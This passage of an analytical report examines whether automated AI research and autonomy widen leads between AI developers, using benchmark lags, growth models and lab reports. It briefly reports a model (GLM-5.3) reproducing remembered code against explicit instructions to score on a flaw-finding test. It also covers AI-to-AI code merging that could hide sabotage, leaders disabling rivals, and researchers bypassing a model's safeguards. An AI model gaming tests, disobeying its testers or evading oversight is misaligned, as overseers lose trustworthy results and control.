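The wider gap in version 5 may not be an effect of autonomy, because Artificial Analysis changed several things besides giving more weight to practical agent work. According to its post on version 4.3, archived by The Code, agent tasks had 30% of the weight, general tests 30%, coding 20% and scientific reasoning 20%. Version 5 gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests, and some of the individual tests are new. Tests with private questions or answers now have 60% of the weight, up from 45%. Developers can't train models on questions they have never seen, so models that had done well partly because of familiar questions would lose points even if the tasks required no more independence than before.

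Scores on the individual tests don't vary consistently with autonomy either. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents carry out multi-step jobs on a computer. But on Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 34%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Its deficit was slightly larger on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions that models answer without tools, where it scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus. Artificial Analysis lists the HLE-Diamond questions as public, so the switch to private tests can't explain that part of the gap.

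The new index also spreads scores more widely in general. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its highest and lowest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, and the same gap for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled to 20. These comparisons are of a model with itself, so a point in version 5 doesn't mean the same as a point in version 4.3. If the gap between Kimi and the leader had grown by the same proportions, it would have gone from 3 points to between 4 and 6. The rest of the increase must come from the choice of tests, their weights and the private questions, and the published scores don't separate these effects.

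Even the index's longest projects give small errors little chance to build up. AA-Briefcase, which has 15% of the weight, simulates business projects that last several weeks, with two to five tasks a week. Agents do each task in a separate run and don't carry over their own earlier work. For some later tasks, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same files in place of what the agent would have produced. This makes scoring fairer, because one early failure doesn't ruin the rest of the project. But it also replaces bad work before the next task begins, as a supervisor might, so the benchmark can't measure how far apart two agents would be after several weeks of building on their own mistakes.

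## Does automated AI research favour whoever is ahead?

AI research is an unusual long task because it can produce better AI researchers. Bostrom and Kokotajlo argue that a developer slightly ahead could extend its lead if each improvement makes the next one easier. But the lead could shrink if improvements get harder to find or rivals copy them quickly, even if machines do all the work.

### Two developers and one exponent

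Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two developers have handed all their research to AI. They have equal computing power, and each one's capability, A, grows at this rate:

growth of A per year = A^b

The exponent b describes how much a better system speeds up progress. If b is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, so capability grows by a constant percentage. If b is above 1, that percentage rises as the system improves, and if b is below 1, it falls. Let the follower start at 1 and the leader at 1.2:

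| b | Leader after one year | Follower after one year | Leader divided by follower | Leader minus follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 2.72 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 5.87 | 4.00 | 1.47 | 1.87 |

The ratio falls when b is 0.5, stays at 1.2 when b is 1, and rises when b is 1.5. The difference starts at 0.2 and grows in every row. The time lag stays at about two months because the follower moves along the same curve as the leader. So when b is 0.5, whether the gap shrinks, grows or stays the same depends on how it is measured.

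Now let the follower copy. As in Gan's model, it gains a share δ of the gap on top of its own research:

follower's growth per year = A^b + δ × (leader's A − follower's A)

If b is 1, any amount of copying shrinks the ratio. If b is 1.5, the result depends on timing. If δ is 1 per year, copying closes about 8% of the gap each month, slightly less than Gan assumed. The ratio then falls from 1.2 to about 1.14 over eleven months, whereas without copying it would have risen to about 1.42. After that it rises, returning to 1.2 by about month 18, because the leader's research keeps accelerating while the speed of copying stays the same. (In this model the leader's capability becomes infinite in month 22, so real limits would intervene before then.) Followers can avoid eventually falling further behind only if their copying speeds up along with the research.

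### The returns to software research

Whether b is above or below 1 is an empirical question, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate something close to it. It considers a case where AI does all the work of improving AI software while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Its toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes three, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

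Forethought summarises this in a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, and a workforce that has also doubled finishes it in the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the two-developer illustration each doubling takes 2^(1 − b) times as long, so the two models match when:

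b = 2 − 1/r

Both parameters cross from slowing down to speeding up at 1. The estimates of r come from Epoch AI's studies of how fast algorithms improved as more people worked on them:

| Field | Estimate of r | Corresponding b |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 1.29 |
| Learning to play games from limited data | 1.6 | 1.38 |
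| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition because it is closest to today's AI. These figures cover only efficiency, so Forethought raises them to allow for new capabilities and improvements made after training, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers that to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was also growing. This range corresponds to values of b from 0 to 1.5, which covers nearly every outcome in the illustration.

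Forethought's later central estimate of 1.2 gives a b of about 1.17. At that value, a year of automated research would raise the ratio between the two developers only from 1.2 to about 1.25. The follower could initially stop the ratio from rising by copying just 1.3% of the gap each month. So even if software progress feeds on itself, the leader gains much less than one would expect from the word "explosion", unless returns are near the top of Forethought's range or copying almost stops.

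A leader can still get a large temporary advantage when returns are low. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, though Forethought calls this a "fizzle". If a rival automates its research four months after the leader, the leader's software is nearly eight times as good as the rival's when the rival starts. Four months later the ratio is below three, and it keeps falling. The leader could use those months to work on safety or, as in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's accounts, to disable its rival.

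### When chips limit the loop

An automated researcher needs computing power to test its ideas as well as to think of them. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million extra researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little. This objection is the main reason Forethought lowered its best guess, but Forethought also suggests ways round the problem. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And automated researchers could catch more bugs before experiments start and stop unpromising experiments early.

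Training time is a separate limit, because a leading model can take months to train. Forethought thinks this would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for instance, a developer can finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful system.

If AI research continues to depend heavily on experiments, automating it favours the developer with the most chips, who may not be the one with the best model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The paper also cites evidence that algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. A follower with few chips would then gain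 less than the leader from an exact copy of the leader's algorithm.

The need for new hardware could also help a follower narrow the gap. In what Forethought elsewhere calls a "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows until better chips or more factories allow the next burst of progress. A lead built on software alone would shrink in the meantime, because the follower could still find easy improvements after the leader had run out of them.

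### From better models to a richer country

A leader could also pull ahead by using its AI to earn money and spending that money on more hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models this for two countries or groups of countries. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter. The lead is in income, and it doesn't require the leader to conquer or coerce anyone.

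The model follows four gaps between the leader and the follower. Technology is how good each side's AI is, deployment is how widely its economy uses that AI, hardware is how much it has to run the AI on, and capital is everything else it has built, such as factories. All the gaps are logarithms, so a constant gap means a constant ratio. After an initial head start has faded, three of them change as follows:

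growth of technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

growth of deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − τ × hardware shortfall

growth of hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the follower catches up by copying or investing, while a positive λx means better AI produces even better AI faster than knowledge spreads. The other terms link the gaps. Wider use of AI generates experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and income pays for hardware (μ). A leader can't benefit from deployment it lacks the hardware to run, so the usable gap is the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. When deployment exceeds what the hardware can run, the τ term reduces it.

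Capital enters through the income gap, and Sytsma considers economies where investment responds to new opportunities quickly and economies where it responds slowly. Together with plentiful or scarce hardware, this gives four cases:

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | The lead grows if technology and deployment reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up | The lead grows if extra income buys hardware fast enough to loosen the limit |
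| Investment responds slowly | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | The lead grows if income, hardware, deployment and technology reinforce one another despite the delays |

When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades if the technology and deployment gaps, taken together, tend to shrink by themselves and the loop between them is weaker than that tendency. When both λ terms are negative, the loop is weak enough if β × ρ is smaller than λx × λz. In one of Sytsma's examples, each gap shrinks by itself at about 20% a year, so λx × λz is 0.04. The links between the gaps are very strong, at 0.9 each, so β × ρ is 0.81 and the lead grows. A country could therefore pull away without self-improving AI, because using AI widely teaches it how to make AI better.

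A hardware shortage slows this loop, but it can also protect the leader's advantage. If extra income lets the leader build data centres faster than the follower, the shortage holds back the follower more.

### What the simulations assume

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters, varying the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In about 21% of the runs the system was stable, so the lead would fade. In about 28% the lead was self-reinforcing but hadn't reached a hundredfold income gap after 20 years, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer. In the remaining 51% the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. The results for the shortest and longest head starts were:

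| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start barely changed how often a lead lasted, but it made the lasting ones more extreme.

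The 51% depends mostly on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so it isn't a forecast. The simulations drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about 62% of them assumed self-reinforcing AI research from the start. Those runs accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. The gap grew that large in roughly 78% of the runs that assumed self-reinforcing research and in about 5% of the others. The 5% is the relevant figure for someone who thinks copying outweighs self-improvement.

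The upper limit for λx also depends on Forethought's estimate that full automation would speed up software progress three to six times. To get the limit from this estimate, Sytsma assumed that half of that progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader. Nobody has measured either fraction. There is also no data on β and ρ, so Sytsma drew their values from between 0 and 1.

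Sytsma then tested what the follower could do about it. In each run that reached a hundredfold gap, the follower intervened when the leader first became five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" stands for measures such as export controls that slow both the leader's research and its use of hardware. "Ecosystem containment" stands for measures that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. These are the shares of runs in which the intervention kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20:

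| Intervention | Research is self-reinforcing | Research is not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When research was self-reinforcing, strong denial worked in about 25% of runs if the follower applied it early, and the share fell quickly as the follower waited. But when research wasn't self-reinforcing, it worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, and that governments should prepare before they are certain.

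That advice needs two qualifications. Denial looks weak against self-reinforcing research partly because of how it was modelled: the medium version lowers λx by only 0.04, when λx can be as high as 0.50. Sytsma also tested interventions only in runs that were heading for a hundredfold gap. A real government would sometimes act against a lead that would have faded anyway, and might provoke a conflict by doing so, which the simulations don't account for.

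In the model, Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that it works reliably, and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. Sytsma shows that imperfect substitution wouldn't rule out a decisive advantage, though it would make additional AI less valuable. The assumption about control is harder to relax. Developers would have the least time to check each new system in the runs with the fastest progress, so the leader is most likely to lose control of its AI in those runs. A country that lost control of its AI would not have gained an advantage over anyone. λ also stays constant, so followers in the model don't try harder as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did, a gap that otherwise grows without limit could settle at some very large size.

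### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Forethought and Sytsma describe what might follow once AI research is largely automatic. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists that includes Parker Whitfill, who made the argument for fast followers, ask how strong the loop is today. They call progress self-sustaining if it would accelerate without any additional researchers or computing power. Their "total elasticity", the percentage by which research output rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, plays the role of b in the two-developer illustration. The condition that it exceeds 1 becomes:

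return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is in effect Forethought's r. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability, as measured by the ECI, at 6.5. For the three terms to multiply to at least 1, the middle term, the effect of capability on research productivity, must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means an extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

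Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per ECI point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below the 15% threshold, so the loop doesn't yet seem to sustain itself. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about ninefold over the same 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

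The gap between 9% and 15% makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every source of improvement, rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% gain. But if the engineers were really only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, and the loop would fall short of the threshold under either estimate.

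An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. In an invented example, productivity doubles over the first 12 points and doubles again over the last 4. The average gain is still 9% per point, but the gain over the last 4 is 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Even if automated AI research favours the leader, the advantage might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process costs almost nothing, training as a whole is only about twice as efficient as before, and progress slows until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI may get better at writing code and tuning algorithms much faster than at work that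 is harder to check. A leader could therefore be far ahead in AI research while its model remained only slightly better at running a business.

Money provides another feedback loop, because a developer with a better model earns more and can buy more chips to help build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly already happening within individual companies. The loop could favour the leader even if AI did no research, as reinvestment does in Sytsma's model.

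### What the laboratories report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, and according to Help Net Security, people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

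These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation doesn't by itself show that each improvement adds to the capacity for the next. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the amount of code each of its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August Risk Report says that AI makes research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

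Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how both can be true. If a task takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose, as an invented example, that writing code took half of a research team's time. If coding became eight times faster, the team would work only about 1.8 times faster overall, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Even instant coding would only double the team's speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

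A developer could remove that bottleneck by letting its AI merge code that no person has read, which is how Yudkowsky thought a less careful project might get ahead. One AI system would then shape the next without anyone checking for errors or sabotage.

The closest thing to an independent check is METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data, which estimated that AI made work on well-defined tasks about twice as fast. This doesn't necessarily contradict the August report, since the examination came later and covered the kind of work that AI does best. Nearly all the other evidence comes from companies measuring themselves, and they have reasons to report both high figures, which attract investors, and low ones, which may attract less attention from regulators.

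### One developer pulling away, or several automating together

Anthropic and OpenAI announced progress in automating research in the same month, which suggests that several developers are doing it at once. Their announcements can't show who is ahead, because Anthropic reports what share of its work is automated and OpenAI reports passing a milestone. A company could lead on Anthropic's measure just by giving its agents more freedom.

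Public comparisons in March showed little sign of a runaway leader. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives that month's ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. A 22-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. But the ratings come from only one month into the six in which Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose so sharply. They may also miss differences in week-long research projects, because they reflect how people judge individual answers.

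The two-developer illustration suggests that if several developers are automating at the same time and b is above 1, the gap between them in ECI points should grow while the lag in months stays about the same. If the lag also grows, the leader has an advantage the others lack, such as more chips or discoveries it has kept secret. If the lag shrinks, the others are probably catching up by copying the leader. The comparison would have to include models that the companies use internally, because a leader that keeps its best model to itself will look closer to its rivals than it is.

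Cunningham and colleagues list the data that companies could publish without revealing much. The most useful would be how fast each company's algorithms are improving, how it divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of its technical advances came from AI. With the same figures from two or more companies, outsiders could calculate whether the leader gets more progress from each unit of research effort than its rivals. There are currently no public figures for spending on AI systems that do research.

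An experiment would be more convincing than accounts, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a criterion for one. It counts a system as contributing to real self-improvement if the system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. The full criterion requires this to continue from one system to the next. A developer could test it by giving two successive models the same improvement to find, with the same chips and the same amount of human help, and comparing how much work each needed. If two developers ran the test on the same task, they would learn whether the work needed was falling faster for the leader. They could then repeat the test without human help to find out how much of the difference depends on autonomy.

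## How quickly do followers match the leaders?

No company publishes the data needed to compare how fast two companies' AI systems improve their successors. Researchers instead use public test scores to measure how long a follower takes to match a leader. Their results for 2026 range from about two to seven months, depending on the skill, the date and the rule for what counts as a match.

### Open-weight models

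In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the best closed models since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval of 0 to 14. Sometimes the gap closed completely, as it did when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Epoch rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

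"Level" here means the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Llama scored 128.1 and Claude 130. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May, scored 128.4, so a rule requiring Llama to score higher would have put it at least ten weeks behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the stricter rule to another index and found that Llama was 71 days behind at release, which is the time between the releases of GPT-4o and Llama.

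Epoch AI found a four-month lag and an 8-point gap (interval 7 to 11 points) for early 2026. Both are slightly larger than the earlier figures, but they are weak evidence of a trend, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and Epoch also changed how it averages. In 2025 it took each score that both groups had reached and measured how much later the open models got there, which left out scores that no open model had reached yet. In 2026 it measured the lag each day, so a long wait for the next open release counts in full.

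The point gaps are even harder to compare. Epoch AI refits all its scores together as new results come in, so an old model's score can change. In 2025, Epoch compared its 7-point gap to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the 2026 edition, which gives each model one score instead of one for each effort setting, those two models are less than 3 points apart.

### Why four months goes with eight points

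The best closed score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month. Four months at that speed comes to 5 points, not 8. Most of the difference arises because Epoch gives open models the benefit of the doubt when it measures months but not when it measures points. Some of its 2026 scores show how this works:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
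| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

At the end of May, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was almost 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. If Kimi must match a model's score to count as level with it, Kimi was at least six months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher in November. But suppose chance could explain the 2.6-point gap between Kimi and GPT-5.2 Pro, but not the 4.3-point gap between Kimi and GPT-5.3 Codex. Kimi would then count as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model of early February, and its lag would be less than four months.

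Epoch estimates how much chance could affect the scores by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculating every model's score. It counts an open model as caught up if the model beats the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient, since a model can lose in 94% of the samples and still count as caught up.

Epoch gets a six-month lag when it requires a higher score. At 1.25 points a month, six months comes to 7.5 points, which is close to the measured gap of 8, so the six-month figure is the better one to compare with a gap in points. The four-month figure is more useful to a government worried about misuse, because it gives an early date by which an open model might be as strong as a given closed one.

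Followers seem to get this close with much less computing power. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored about 2 points lower. Epoch estimates that training it took about an eleventh as much computing as training GPT-5, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, six months of general progress would reduce the computing needed by a factor of only about 1.7. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may have achieved the rest of the reduction by learning from its rivals, or its model may be better at benchmarks than at other work.

 

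### A newer estimate

Raschka's figures run to 3 December 2026 and use the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models on the same scale over time. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

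A lag at release is the smallest that a model will ever have. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was then 93 days behind. If each new open leader is L months behind at release, and a new one arrives every R months, then:

average lag = L + R/2

If a follower were two months behind at each release and released a new model every four months, its lag would average four months. So short lags at release are consistent with Epoch's longer averages, even before accounting for the different tests.

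### Changes at the top

The leading closed models overtake one another much faster. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

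Epoch counts models rather than companies, so the old and new leaders can come from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro exactly seven weeks after the older model's release. The Decoder points out that newer leaders also take over with smaller jumps. The margins of error are several points wide, so some of the changes may be noise.

In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 first with scores of 169. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 157 in early September, so one release cut Google's gap with the leaders from about 12 points to 3. The gap between two developers can change that much within weeks.

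The lead has moved again since then, at least on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 65 and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 was also first on the Progress Index on 3 December.

Models with close scores can still get different results on long tasks. Epoch also has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game that requires long stretches of unassisted play. The best models win over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models Epoch tested win almost none. Every model plays alone at both settings, so the wider gap comes from difficulty rather than a change in autonomy.

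### A longer lag in cybersecurity

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160. That is above GPT-5.4 from March (157), but below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

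Three months earlier, AISI had reported that the gap was narrowing. It put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, depending on whether the tasks were short or long, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

Both findings can be right, partly because they use different end dates. AISI counted from the release of a closed model to the release of GLM-5.2. Epoch counted up to mid-October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) discussed GLM-5.3 by 21 August. That date is about four months after GPT-5.5 and about five and a half months after GPT-5.4, and both gaps fall within AISI's range.

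The leading models had also improved sharply. AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as two of the largest advances in cyber capability since it began testing. When GLM-5.2 matched a February model in June, it was only four months behind, but the next models it had to match were much more capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The lag, measured in months, can therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows. AISI would have to test GLM-5.3 itself to show whether the lag has since lengthened.

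A follower can also reach a dangerous ability before it matches the leader's score. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could, on its own, build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a security flaw) from start to finish. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that similarly capable models had arrived without meaningful safeguards. Its authors work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

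### Old tests and familiar answers

Cloutier and colleagues argue against using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure open and closed models from every year, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Its designers usually choose tasks that are hard for the best models at the time. Once followers can do those tasks too, the gap seems to have closed, even if followers still do much worse on newer tasks. Epoch's index reduces this problem by combining old and new tests, but a new model may have results for few of the tests that would separate it from its rivals.

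Developers can also train models for tests they know. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. That would make the published lags too short. Epoch adds its own test runs and independent leaderboards to the results that developers report, which limits developers' ability to publish only flattering scores but doesn't undo training aimed at a public test.

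A model may also get answers from memory without any deliberate tuning. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some it only supported a finding the model had already made. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. A score for finding flaws may therefore partly measure memory. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the test doesn't show that GLM-5.3's estimated lag behind them is too short.

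### Models that outsiders can't fully test

A leader can also look weaker than it is because the public gets a restricted version. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public model refused advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Someone who tests the public version and counts refusals as failures will underestimate Astra's capabilities and its lead over GLM-5.3. Testing the full version would measure that lead correctly, but it would include capabilities most customers can't use.

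For an attacker without special access, the weaker model, GLM-5.3, may be the more capable one in practice. It refused none of the 13 attack scenarios in Irregular's main evaluation, and Fasano and colleagues got round its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. OpenAI has since limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

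Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the previous generation, Fable 5, handed roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal instead, and had to either pass the task to Opus 4.8 or mark it as failed.

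That choice can move a score by several points. If Fable 5 would have solved 60% of the blocked tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 40%, passing them to Opus lowers Fable's overall score by 1.6 percentage points, while marking them as failures lowers it by 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the next version still often refused tasks close to biology or cybersecurity. Mythos 5 posed a bigger problem. Anthropic said it had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, but independent testers couldn't check this because the model wasn't public.

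Public comparisons leave out models that a company uses only internally. If a leader tests each model privately for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, a measured lag of four months means a real lag of seven. If both wait equally long, the delays cancel out. Raschka and Epoch both warn that companies may have stronger private models, but neither can say how much stronger they are.

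Autonomy probably widens these hidden gaps. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could build exploits without help, and companies have the same reason to restrict other abilities that become dangerous once a model can work alone. Lags measured from publicly released models would then be least reliable for the abilities that matter most.

### What the lags show about autonomy

Between 2023 and 2026, AI systems went from answering questions to working for hours, while the average lag of open-weight models grew from about three months to about four. If autonomy strongly favoured the leaders, the lag might have grown more. But even a steady lag can mean a growing difference in what systems can do alone. If followers trail in time horizon by as long as they do on Epoch's index, a 3.5-month lag with horizons doubling every seven months makes the leader's horizon 1.4 times the follower's.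 A four-month lag with horizons doubling every four months makes it twice as long. Most of that increase comes from faster progress, since the ratio would have risen to 1.8 even if the lag had stayed at 3.5 months.

Developers also learned to train models that reason before they answer, and the companies releasing open weights changed. Meta's open model matched the leader in 2024, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through the company's own service. By December 2026, the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the leader, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag therefore depends partly on which companies publish their weights, and one company's decision could double it without any change in how models work.

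Epoch's test of AI models on its own office work comes closer to measuring independence. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with about the same background information a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt and no human help. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. This result would be expected if followers fall further behind when they work alone, but equally if open models are tuned for public benchmarks, because no developer could have trained for these tasks. Epoch didn't repeat the tasks with a person helping, which might have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

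The longer lag in cybersecurity, where agents often have to work through many steps, is not necessarily an effect of autonomy. A weakness in one particular skill can produce a lag just as long. Open-weight models are about seven months behind on another Epoch test, which asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and measures visual and spatial reasoning rather than long unassisted work.

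## What happens when unequal agents deal with one another?

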